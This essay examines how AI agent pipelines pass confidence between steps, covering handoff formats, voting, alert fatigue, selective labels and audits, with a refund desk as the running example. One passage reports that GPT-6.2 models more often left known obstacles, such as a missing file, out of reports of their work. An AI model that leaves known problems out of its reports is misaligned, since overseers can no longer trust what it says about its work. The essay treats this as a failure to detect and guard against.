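Doubt at one step often doesn't reach the next. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* that the interfaces between steps pass on decisions and drop the doubt behind them. Suppose an agent choosing among three search queries gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 in one case, and 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 in another. The interface passes on only the top query, so the search tool receives the same text both times.

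No later step can recover the lost doubt from the query alone, because identical text always produces identical scores. Shi and colleagues measure the loss by the entropy of the agent's choice, which is zero when one option is certain and highest when all are equally likely. The sure choice loses 0.33 bits and the near-tie loses 1.58, almost the maximum for three options. This loss may lead to what they call "confidence laundering", in which a shaky decision arrives as a well-formed query or a completed field and the next step treats it as more reliable than it is.

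Not every near-tie is worth reporting, though. The three queries might be different wordings of the same search that would all find the right page. The near-tie would then reflect uncertainty about how to phrase the search, with little doubt about the answer.

In one experiment, Shi and colleagues found that every downstream model they tested was less overconfident when it received a signal about the upstream model's uncertainty. That is encouraging, but a signal that made the next model doubt everything would have the same effect, much as the bug-hunting prompt did with GPT-5.2-Codex.

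Their other main experiment does test discrimination. A small model, Qwen-1.5B, used web search to answer questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several sources. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers grouped the answers by meaning. Questions with widely scattered answers counted as uncertain. A second component then had to predict which questions were uncertain from what the model passed to it.

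| Passed on with the answer | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.618 | 70.3% |
| A single uncertainty score | 0.667 | 76.7% |
| A description of the uncertainty in words | 0.785 | 79.2% |
| The model's internal state | 0.874 | 89.3% |

The score helped a little, the description helped more, and the internal state helped most. The accuracy figures, unlike the AUROC figures, may make the first three rows look better than they should. About 79% of the questions were highly uncertain by the paper's strict definition, so if the same definition applied here, a predictor that always predicted "uncertain" would have done about as well as the one with the description.

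More importantly, the target was whether the model's answers would vary, and a model that makes the same mistake 20 times shows no variation. The internal state was therefore a good signal of uncertainty, but a gate also has to catch consistent mistakes. Still, a simple rule could not have predicted the uncertainty. HotpotQA's own difficulty labels hardly predicted it, since 78% of easy questions and 77% of hard ones were highly uncertain.

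### When a step states no confidence

The next step treats a message such as "task complete" or a bare "approve" as certain. Suppose the step that checks the order is right 75% of the time but passes on only `"within_window": true`. The step that sets the amount assumes this is true and correctly states 0.90 confidence in its own work. The last gate acts on the 0.90, although the chance that both steps are right is 0.75 × 0.90, or about 0.68.

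A report of completed work can also leave out problems the model knew about. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which includes a section on a test called Blocker Deception, describes the models in its summary as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026).

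This differs from the overconfidence of coding agents that misjudge their own patches, because here the model knows about the problem. Better self-assessment won't help if the model has noticed that the file is missing but leaves that out of the report. Asking for a confidence number may not help either, since the model could give an accurate 95 for the part of the work it completed.

OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. A pipeline can go further and require a field for obstacles, rejecting any output that leaves it blank. The model can still write "none", but an audit can count how often that is false. Code can detect some obstacles without a report, for example by testing whether a file exists before accepting "done".

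### What should a handoff contain?

Even an accurate confidence number leaves out why the model is unsure. Shi and colleagues argue that the next step needs to know the reason, because different doubts need different remedies. The refund desk might be only 70% sure because the delivery date is missing, because the customer's photo is blurred, or because the policy doesn't mention cracked lids. It should look up the date in the first case, ask for another photo in the second, and send the third to a person.

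This argument is strong only when the next step can do several things. Under Chow's rule, a gate that can either pay a refund or send the case to a reviewer needs only the probability that the refund is right. A better description of the doubt would help the gate only if someone first used it to improve that probability.

For a pipeline with more options, the simplest remedy is to add the alternatives and the evidence to the output:

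```
{
  "decision": "approve",
  "confidence": 70,
  "confidence_refers_to": "order is inside the 30-day window",
  "alternative": "reject",
  "missing": ["delivery_date"],
  "evidence": ["order_date", "customer_message"]
}
```

Code can act on this with a fixed rule. If the "missing" list contains a delivery date, for example, the code queries the courier and runs the step again. The format works between any two models, and a person can read it after something goes wrong. But it uses more tokens, especially if every step adds to the doubts passed on from earlier steps.

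How useful written doubt is depends on the model that writes it. In *LProp* (2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested an existing method, AUQ, in which the agent keeps its stated confidence and explanations in memory and reconsiders when it is unsure. With Qwen3-8B, the AUROC of the final confidence was between 0.59 and 0.70 on four sets of questions. With Mistral-7B it was between 0.37 and 0.42 on three of the four, which means the model was usually more confident when it was wrong, and a pipeline would have done better without its notes.

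### Passing on internal states

The laundering paper proposes passing part of the model's internal state to the next model. The sender could convert the state to a risk score, compress it into a few vectors that the next model reads as part of its prompt, or pass the activations directly. The score is the easiest to use, but it again reduces the state to a single number.

LProp is a follow-up that tests the idea. The first step reads private evidence and lists candidate answers. For each candidate, it passes on a probability and 64 numbers that summarise the model's activations. The receiving step can't read the private evidence, but it gets new evidence of its own. A small trained network uses the new evidence and what the first step passed on to revise the probabilities. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the first step reads the opening third of the passage and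 the receiving step gets the rest in two parts.

LProp had the highest answer scores and the highest AUROC in all eight combinations of model and question set. On BoolQ with Qwen3-8B, it answered 83.1% of questions correctly, compared with 78.7% for the best of four other methods, and its AUROC was 0.80 compared with 0.70. On mathematics questions with the same model, its accuracy was only 0.3 percentage points higher than that of the next best method. On average, LProp used 61% fewer tokens than AUQ.

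Three of the rival methods were designed only to estimate uncertainty, so the researchers added a step in which the model reconsidered its answer. LProp, by contrast, trained on between 512 and 4,096 questions from each kind of task. A fairer comparison changes only what one step passes to the next. With Qwen3-8B, the full version of LProp ended with more correct answers on all four question sets than versions that passed on only probabilities or a 128-token text summary. This suggests that the activations carried useful information that the probabilities and the short summary left out.

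But none of these versions passed on the private evidence itself. A refund pipeline can usually do that, because the order record is a few lines of text. Passing internal states looks most attractive when the evidence is too long or too sensitive to share.

They also have practical costs:

- The method needs the model's activations, and commercial providers often withhold even token probabilities.
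- Shi and colleagues warn that the numbers may not carry over from one model to another. In their tests, the sender and the receiver were the same model. If the shop changes either one, it may have to train the connection again.
- Nobody can audit 64 numbers by reading them. If a wrong refund leads to a complaint, "delivery date missing" explains something and a row of decimals doesn't.

The laundering paper suggests adding a readable summary where people need to inspect the handoff. The summary brings back some of the overhead of text, and someone still has to check that it matches the internal state. So structured text looks like the better choice for the refund desk, even though the internal state did better in the tests.

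### Scoring the whole run

Another approach leaves the handoffs unchanged and analyzes the run afterward. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) convert the token probabilities from every step into 48 features. These cover how confidence changes between steps, how unstable it is within a step, how the run starts and ends, and how long the run is. A logistic regression trained on runs labeled as successes or failures weights the features and converts the total to a probability of success. One version drops most of the less useful features to avoid overfitting.

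They compared this score with the agent's stated confidence and with the average token probability of its last step, on short factual questions (SimpleQA) and two harder academic tests (GPQA and HLE).

| Signal | SimpleQA: ECE | AUROC | GPQA: ECE | AUROC | HLE: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.121 | 0.655 | 0.454 | 0.593 | 0.656 | 0.614 |
| Last step | 0.101 | 0.699 | 0.424 | 0.614 | 0.686 | 0.604 |
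| Last step, temperature-scaled | 0.071 | 0.698 | 0.139 | 0.610 | 0.436 | 0.628 |
| Whole run, fewer features | 0.068 | 0.752 | 0.102 | 0.706 | 0.031 | 0.644 |

ECE on HLE fell from 0.656 to 0.031. This is the most striking result but the least useful for a gate, because AUROC rose only from 0.614 to 0.644. Most of the drop in ECE probably came from learning that runs on HLE usually fail, which a fixed low confidence score would also reflect. Temperature scaling can't lower confidence that far, but Platt scaling might have achieved much of the same reduction.

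The results on SimpleQA and GPQA are better evidence for the method. On both, AUROC was about 0.10 higher than with stated confidence, so the earlier steps contained information about failure that the final report lacked. This fits with uncertainty accumulating across steps, since 0.90 can be the right confidence for the last step alone when the chain as a whole is much less certain.

The method needs token probabilities at every step and a set of labelled runs. In the SimpleQA comparison, 100 to 400 runs were enough for it to beat more complex learned models. A general version, trained on several kinds of task, had the lowest ECE on GAIA, a test of planning and tool use that it wasn't trained on. Some developers may therefore be able to skip the labelling.

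Timing is a harder problem for the refund desk, because a score for the whole run arrives only after the run ends, when the money may already have been sent. Either the payment has to wait for the score, or the code has to score the unfinished run before each irreversible action. Zhang and colleagues at Salesforce propose applying the same features to partial runs, which provide less information.

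### Votes and debates

The shop could instead have several agents judge the same refund and weight their votes by confidence. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* describes systems in which agents attach a confidence to each message so that others can decide how much weight to give it.

The way a pipeline combines confidence scores can change its decision. Suppose one agent says "approve" with a confidence of 0.90, and two say "reject" with 0.60 each. Adding the scores gives 0.90 for approval and 1.20 for rejection, so the pipeline rejects. But if the agents' errors are independent, their scores are accurate and both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the right method is to multiply the odds. The odds that approval is correct are then 9 × (2/3) × (2/3) = 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80.

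One confident agent should sometimes outvote two hesitant ones, provided its stated confidence is accurate. If the confident agent is right only 60% of the time when it says 0.90, the probability that approval is correct is 0.40, and the shop should reject. This is a danger when the agents run on different models. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated its coding work and Claude Opus 5 underrated its own, so an uncorrected vote between them would lean towards Sol whichever was right. Recalibrating a single gate does no more than moving its threshold, but recalibrating the agents in a vote can change which answer wins, so each model needs its own recalibration first.

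Shared errors do more damage here than in a chain. Two independent approvals at 0.90 give odds of 81 to 1, or a probability of 0.988, which is above the shop's threshold of 0.96. If both agents relied on the same wrong delivery date, the second approval adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.90. A majority vote of three agents, each right 90% of the time, can be right anywhere from 85% of the time, which is worse than one agent alone, to 100%, depending on how their errors overlap.

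Debate can create this kind of overlap. Suppose one of the two hesitant agents reads the confident agent's message and switches from "reject" at 0.60 to "approve" at 0.70. Multiplying the odds now gives 14 to 1, a probability of 0.93, up from 0.80. Some of that increase is justified if the agent switched because the message pointed to a photo it had overlooked. But if it switched because the other agent sounded sure, the vote has counted one opinion twice.

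By this reasoning, debate should help when agents bring different evidence or can check each other's arguments, and should spread errors when they mostly exchange conclusions and confidence. The evidence from cascades is consistent with this, although models in a cascade don't discuss their answers. JEV and GPT-6 Astra did better together than GPT-6 Astra alone because they made different mistakes.

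A pipeline can limit the double counting by recording every agent's answer and confidence before any of them reads the others' messages. If an agent later changes its vote, the code can require it to name the new evidence, and keep the original vote if it names none.

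## Which findings on alert fatigue apply to machines?

When the refund desk escalates a case, it raises an alarm that a person or program has to respond to. People who receive many false or unimportant alarms may respond later, less often or not at all, which is called alert fatigue. Researchers have studied it for decades in hospitals, control rooms and security teams. Some of their findings depend on human attention and don't apply to software, but others follow from arithmetic and apply to any receiver.

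### Alarms in hospitals

For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors of 461 intensive-care patients at a San Francisco hospital over 31 days. The monitors sounded 187 times per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% false. Of 168 correct alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a potentially fatal fast rhythm, 93% marked episodes too short to need treatment.

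These numbers measure the burden of alarms but not its effect, because the researchers didn't count responses. As an example of the effect, they cite a patient's death that made the news in 2010. The monitor had given several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing them.

Responses are easier to count for drug alerts, the on-screen warnings doctors see when prescribing. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. But expert reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of the overrides appropriate, depending on the study.

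The 29.4% comes from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*, which covers drugs that can harm the kidneys. Prescribers who triggered more than 20 of these alerts overrode 90.5% of them, compared with an average of 70% for the rest. That looks like fatigue, but overriding could also increase the number of alerts, because a doctor who overrides an alert keeps prescribing the drug and so triggers the alert again.

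### Why people ignore alarms

Alert fatigue has at least three explanations. One is habituation, in which a person responds less to an alarm as it repeats, even though it is as accurate as ever. Another is overload, in which alarms arrive faster than anyone can deal with them. The third is rational discounting. If nine alarms in ten are false and there is no way to check them, ignoring them all may be the best policy. As a hospital clinician said in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved".

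False alarms make people respond less to later alarms. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect. Breznitz's *Cry Wolf* (1984) has chapters on how the effect depends on the probability of the threat and on whether explaining the false alarms can restore credibility. The effect could come from habituation, discounting or both.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested discounting directly. They had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant in which an alarm system flagged faulty containers. The students were split into five groups, with 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of alarms being true, and couldn't check an alarm before acting on it. A right decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so the best policy was to obey every alarm if more than half were true and ignore them all if fewer were.

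On average, the students came fairly close. By the second half of the experiment, they responded to about 16% of alarms when 10% were true, and to nearly all when 70% or 90% were true. Individuals varied more. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, 16 responded to some but not others, and three responded to nearly all.

Responding to only some alarms lowers the score, though it may feel like a sensible compromise. If 30% of alarms are true, responding to a random 30% of them gives the right decision 58% of the time, while ignoring them all gives 70%. Yet most participants in an earlier experiment by Bliss and colleagues, *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, responded to roughly the same percentage of alarms as were true.

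When Manzey and colleagues let a new group check alarms against other data, the cry-wolf effect shrank greatly. It stayed small when checking took more effort, but adding another task changed the result.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested whether alert fatigue comes from overload or habituation. They studied almost 1.3 million reminders about vaccines, screening and similar care, received by 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of a clinician's reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference. These findings fit overload from clutter, but repeats also tend to be uninformative, so some of the effect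 may come from clinicians discounting them.

Ancker and colleagues looked for habituation by following six new reminders from launch. Only one showed an early peak and then a decline. It was for flu vaccination, so the decline probably came from patients who had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders are not many, and the paper cites a study by Embi and Leonard that found the opposite: responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. Habituation probably happens with some alerts, but on this evidence it is the least certain of the three explanations.

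Removing useless alerts is the obvious remedy, but its benefits are hard to measure. In *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, 55% of the doctors surveyed admitted dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed about 13,000 non-critical alerts a month, and prescribing didn't change significantly. The removed alerts had apparently had little effect, but the result doesn't show that doctors read the remaining ones more carefully.

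Override rates can be misleading because they can fall without any change in behaviour. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the share of alerts that pharmacists overrode fell from 93% to 86% after the hospital dropped irrelevant ones. If pharmacists override 930 of 1,000 alerts and the hospital deletes 500 that they always overrode, pharmacists still override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

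A 2026 trial, *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, measured behaviour more directly. Nurses with a reminder tool adjusted alarm limits more often than a control group and responded faster than they had before.

### Why most flags can be false

Even a good detector gives mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 refund decisions are wrong, and the gate flags 90% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the correct ones. It then flags 90 wrong decisions and 495 correct ones, so only about 15% of the flagged decisions are wrong.

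Manzey and colleagues used this effect to create their five groups. In every group, the alarm system caught 80% of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40% of good ones. Raising the share of faulty containers from about 5% to about 82% alone raised the share of alarms that were true from 10% to 90%.

Catching more errors barely raises the share of flags that are right. If the refund gate flagged all 100 wrong decisions, 17% of its flags would be right. Halving the false flags instead would raise the share to 27%.

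A low share doesn't necessarily make the flags useless, though. With the earlier costs of $2 for a review and $50 for a wrong refund, and a reviewer who is always right, the same gate gives these results at three error rates:

| Wrong decisions | Flags | Flags that are right | Cost of reviews | Losses avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,350 | 67% | $2,700 | $45,000 |
| 1% | 585 | 15% | $1,170 | $4,500 |
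| 0.1% | about 509 | 2% | $1,017 | $450 |

At an error rate of 1%, the reviews are well worth their cost even though 85% of the flags are false, because the shop breaks even when 4% of flags are right. At 0.1%, the reviews cost more than they save. If its model improves that much, the shop should change the gate, even though the gate is no worse at separating right decisions from wrong ones.

This arithmetic and the problem of limited capacity are the same whether the flags go to a person, a stronger model or a fixed rule. Suppose the 585 flags arrive every day and the shop can review 200. If it picks them at random, it will find about 31 of the 90 wrong decisions, and the backlog will grow by 385 cases a day. A shop that escalates to a stronger model can buy more reviews quickly, but it still has a budget. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*,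 collected 115 million alerts from one security centre over four years, or roughly 79,000 a day, which is more than any team of people could read one by one.

### What changes when the receiver is a rule

Habituation doesn't apply to a fixed rule. A line of code that compares the stated confidence with 90 handles the thousandth flag the same way as the first, however many flags arrive in a day.

But a fixed rule also lacks the useful part of human distrust. If a provider's update makes the model give every answer a confidence of 95, the gate will pay every refund the model approves. If the model instead starts giving 80 to answers that are nearly always right, the gate will keep sending them all to review. A clerk who saw the outcomes would probably notice either change.

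People aren't especially good at discounting bad advice either. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the true answers adjusted how much they relied on a language model's advice. But even after feedback that the advice was consistently unhelpful, their reliance fell to roughly chance level only when they had already been very confident in their own answer. This kind of distrust also depends on finding out the right answer, and a clerk who never hears about wrong refunds can't find out.

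Software can keep a record of reliability without getting tired. Suppose the shop starts by treating the model's approvals as if nine had been right and one wrong, an estimate of 90%. Someone then checks 20 approvals and finds eight wrong. The totals are now 21 right out of 30, so the estimate drops to 70%, and the code can stop paying automatically. *BaRe-Mem* (2026) gives language-model agents a more elaborate memory that learns how reliable each source is in different contexts. Both methods need verified outcomes, so the shop has to audit accepted cases as well as escalated ones.

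### Do language models discount unreliable sources?

If the next step in the pipeline is itself a language model, it might develop some distrust too. Chen (2026), in *Trust Between AI Agents*, tested this with escape-room games. Each game has four agents, three running on the model under test and one following a script. To escape, an agent has to give the correct password, which combines the answers to four puzzles. Agents can pay a coin to check a teammate's puzzle. A wrong password kills the agent who gives it, so skipping a check is risky. The table shows the average number of checks per game.

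| Model | No memory of earlier games | Scripted teammate always right | Scripted teammate wrong in first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the six models checked far less once a teammate had proved reliable, and most of them kept checking more after an early failure. They also reacted to the pattern of failures, not just the number. Sonnet aimed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate's puzzle after two failures in a row, but only 24% when the same two failures were far apart. The reliability record described above would treat these two cases the same.

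There were only five runs per model with the reliable teammate and ten for each pattern of failures, so the exact numbers are uncertain. The first column may matter most for a pipeline, because a model that starts every request with an empty context has no record of how often the previous step was wrong. Even if it is good at learning whom to trust, it will treat the thousandth message like the first, as a fixed rule does.

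A model that distrusts a partner also has to choose the right action. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, Chu and Huang (2026) gave seven models 324 scenarios involving imperfect partners, with three decisions in each. The prompts stated the partners' reliability and all the costs, so each decision had a best action that could be calculated. GPT-5.6 Sol chose the best action in all three decisions in 96.9% of scenarios, and Qwen3.8 27B, the weakest model, did so in 56.5%.

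The models often paid for checks that weren't worth the money. In 32 scenarios the best first move was not to check, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of them and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Across all the models, Chu and Huang counted 108 such checks, 61 of which wouldn't have been worth making even if they were free. At the refund desk, a model that did this would fill the review queue with cases where review couldn't change the decision.

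Small models can have the opposite problem to alert fatigue, giving weight to a source they should ignore. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave models with two to three billion parameters four-option questions along with a hint such as "My dog thinks the answer is (X)". For the two models they studied most closely, the hint raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by at least 2 on average. A shift of 2 raises a probability of 25% to about 71%.

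The two models, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 4 E2B, were then told how often the source was right. With four options, a source that is right 25% of the time is no better than guessing, and a hint from a less accurate source is evidence against the answer it suggests. Both models still moved towards the hint when told that the source was never right. Raising the stated accuracy from 5% to 95% should have increased the shift by 5.89, but the increase was only 1.46 in Qwen and 0.40 in Gemma. Even a hint from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" had a small positive effect on average.

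Larger models may handle this better, as GPT-5.6 Sol's results suggest. But if the consumer is a small model, labeling the previous step as often wrong may not be enough, and it would be safer for the code to leave the unreliable answer out of the prompt. Accurate confidence numbers don't solve the problem either, since *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) warns that agents may ignore their peers' confidence even when it is well calibrated.

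None of these experiments tests for habituation, which would require a long run of false alarms in one context, followed by a true one. No such test on language models seems to have been published.

### Where fatigue returns

A pipeline that escalates to people reintroduces human fatigue. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes how escalation failed at the American retailer Target in 2013. New security software detected malware that attackers had installed to steal customers' card data. A team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, but the security team there took no action.

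In a survey of 20 security practitioners, 14 agreed that their tools often gave false positives and two disagreed, while 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming and four didn't. Interviews with 21 practitioners revealed that many of these "false positives" were what analysts call benign triggers, alarms that correctly match a rule but have an innocent explanation.

Low-confidence refunds will produce many cases like this. At the shop's threshold of 0.96, about 24 out of 25 borderline refunds are fine if the stated confidence is accurate. The gate is working as intended, but to the reviewer it will seem to raise too many false alarms.

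Unlike Manzey's first group of students, the refund reviewer can check the order before deciding, which should help as long as there is time to do it. If a long queue makes reviewers careless and raises their error rate from 2% to 20% (both figures are invented), the cost-based threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.76, because many of the escalated cases are no longer worth sending. The evidence on fatigue comes from hospitals and security teams rather than from people who review AI decisions, but there is little reason to expect refund reviewers to be immune.

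Operators may also shorten the queue by changing the gate. The nearest evidence again comes from hospitals. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, describes cases in which hospitals disabled or avoided alarms because nurses' fatigue had previously proved unsustainable. Drew and colleagues also describe staff silencing alarms without checking the patient, or turning them off permanently.

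None of these examples involves a confidence threshold, but lowering one would be an even easier way to get relief. Changing 0.96 to 0.90 takes seconds and immediately shortens the queue. But the code now pays the cases that leave the queue, and any mistakes among them turn up later as losses, if anyone notices them.

Lowering the threshold is sometimes the right decision. If the gate sends 585 cases a day to people who can review 200, sending only the 200 with the lowest confidence is better than leaving a random 385 waiting. But the change looks the same whether the operator weighed the consequences or only wanted a shorter queue.

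Hospitals already face the question of who should be allowed to set alarm limits. Ron, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment*, write that most Israeli hospitals have let only doctors do so, and that this delays responses. Refund reviewers, like nurses, know best which flags are useless. But they benefit from a shorter queue, so it would be sensible to let them propose a new threshold and have someone else check what it would cost.

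## How does a gate fail, and how is the failure noticed?

To work out what a lower threshold would cost, the shop has to know how often its gate pays refunds it shouldn't. It can't get that number from the review queue, because reviewers read only the cases in which the model stated low confidence, not the refunds the code paid on its own.

### Errors that nobody sees

Machine-learning researchers call this the problem of selective labels, where whether anyone learns the right answer to a case depends on an earlier decision about it. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised it in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*, using bail as their example. A court finds out whether a defendant would miss a hearing only if the judge releases that defendant. Medicine has an older version, called "verification bias". If doctors send only some patients for the definitive test, a cheaper test can look more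 or less accurate than it is. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces work on this bias to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

Customer complaints reveal only some of the gate's mistakes. A customer may write in if the shop wrongly refuses a refund, but probably won't after getting $40 by mistake.

Suppose the shop gets 10,000 requests a day, the model proposes to pay them all, and the threshold is 0.96. A wrong refund still costs $50 and a review $2.

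| Stated confidence | Requests a day | Reviewed? | Refunds that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 to 0.90 | 500 | yes | 94% |
| 0.91 to 0.95 | 1,500 | yes | 97% |
| 0.96 to 1.00 | 8,000 | no | 94% |

The shop has data only for the first two rows. In those rows, the model appears underconfident and its accuracy rises with confidence, so a curve fitted to them would predict accuracy of 98% or more in the third row. The shop lowers its threshold to 0.91, which is correct for the second row and saves 50 cents a request, or $750 a day. But the third row contains 480 wrong refunds a day, which cost $24,000. Reviewing all 8,000 requests in that row would have cost $16,000.

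Answers given with high confidence can be worse than those given with low confidence because some faults don't lower the model's confidence. A missing delivery date may lower it, but a wrong one looks like any other date. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that a model trained only on cases with known outcomes has to extrapolate to the rest, and may do so wrongly.

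### What a random audit costs

The remedy is to review a random sample of the refunds that pass. Every accepted refund needs some chance of selection, a condition that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) calls strict overlap. The chances needn't be equal. If the shop audits one in ten sofa refunds and one in a hundred kettle refunds, it can count each audited sofa refund as ten cases and each audited kettle refund as a hundred.

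A 1% audit covers 80 of the 8,000 accepted refunds and costs $160 a day, or about $58,000 a year. Suppose 1% of accepted refunds are normally wrong, and the shop investigates whenever a day's audit finds at least four errors.

| True error rate | Extra losses per day | Chance of an investigation that day |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (normal) | none | 0.9% |
| 2% | $4,000 | 8% |
| 4% | $12,000 | 40% |
| 6% | $20,000 | 71% |

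False alarms occur about once every four months. If the error rate jumps to 6%, the audit triggers an investigation within two days 92% of the time, and shortening one such failure by three days saves enough to pay for a year of auditing. Smaller changes show up only in totals over a longer period. For example, an error rate of 2% produces about eleven errors in a week of audits instead of the usual five or six. If reviewers audit refunds before the money goes out, they also stop the errors they find, which saves about $40 a day even when the error rate is normal.

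If someone checks the results every day and recomputes an ordinary 95% confidence interval each time, the interval will eventually miss the true value. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that accounts for this repetition. It combines scores from language-model judges with human checks on a random 5% to 15% of cases. The method's statistical guarantee held even when the researchers biased the judges or made their errors strongly correlated, because it depends on the random choice of cases. Poor judges affect only the number of human checks needed.

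If the goal is to find errors, it makes sense for a team on a tight budget to review only low-confidence cases. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026), a model sorted patients' drug histories into successive courses of treatment. Getting the remaining error down to 5% meant reviewing 82% of patients in random order, 62% when reviewers started with the lowest stated confidence, and 45% when they used a score built from the evidence in each history. But reviewing in order of confidence doesn't measure the errors left behind, so the team also needs to review a random sample, even if it finds few errors there.

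The sample also has to be large enough. In *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), experts checked the 40 items with the lowest confidence and agreed with the model on 35, then checked 24 random items from the rest and agreed with the model on all of them. By the Clopper-Pearson bound, 24 checks without an error are still compatible with an error rate of almost 12%. The rate among the 40 low-confidence items was 12.5%, so the audit is only weak evidence that the other items were more accurate.

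Auditors' mistakes distort the measured error rate. If 1% of refunds are actually wrong and a reviewer misjudges 2% of both the correct and the wrong ones, the audit will show an error rate of about 3%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to correct for this when the reviewer's error rates are known. The shop would subtract 0.02 from the reported rate and divide by 0.96. Without a correction, random mistakes mostly make a gate too cautious. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) reports that flipping 5% of the labels used to set one gate cut its coverage from 85% to 57%, and flipping 10% cut it to 9%. A tired reviewer who approves everything would have the opposite effect, because the audit would find no errors.

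### When the inputs change

The same paper tested a threshold meant to keep errors at or below 10% on science questions. The researchers set the threshold on token-probability confidence, using an equal mix of easy, medium and hard questions. They then made half of the new questions hard. The error rate exceeded 10% in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about 10% of trials when the mix stayed the same. Qwen's average error rate was still 9.9%, so the average over many trials would not have revealed the problem.

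The researchers defined a hard question as one on which the model had low confidence, so a shift towards such questions might break a confidence threshold almost by definition. When they defined difficulty by another model's scores instead, the limit still failed in 31% to 39% of trials across three models.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) tests gates on requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant can't handle. When these out-of-scope requests made up 30% of the traffic, only 75% of the answers that an old gate accepted were right. Reweighting the checked cases to match the new mix brought accuracy on accepted answers back to 93.5%, but coverage, the share of requests whose answers were accepted, dropped to 45.5%.

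Failures are harder to notice when the requests stay the same but the right answers change. If the shop cuts its return window from 30 days to 14, customers may still write the same messages, so comparing this month's requests with last month's won't reveal the change. In *Available Guardrails*, monitoring caught a 2.5% shift of this kind only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 probes. The shop can audit heavily the week it changes its own policy, but it may not know when a courier changes how it records deliveries.

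Watching a model's average confidence isn't a dependable substitute for checking its answers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested satellite-image models on increasingly corrupted pictures. Refusing the least confident 10% of cases helped on clean images. As the corruption grew, the models made their new errors with high confidence and the benefit disappeared. For the most overconfident models, refusing those cases made results worse.

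### New models and new prompts

A provider's update can change what a model's scores mean while the pipeline's code and threshold stay the same. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, measured this with language models that score research proposals. Those models were grading someone else's work, not stating their confidence, but a pipeline applies a threshold to both kinds of score in the same way.

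After Mistral-Small 3.2 replaced 3.1, 93% of the scores landed on a single value, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. The new model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal but gave nearly all of them the same score. Rewording the prompt restored some of the variation. The same update did not cause this problem on code reviews, so testing it on one kind of work would not have shown how it would perform on another.

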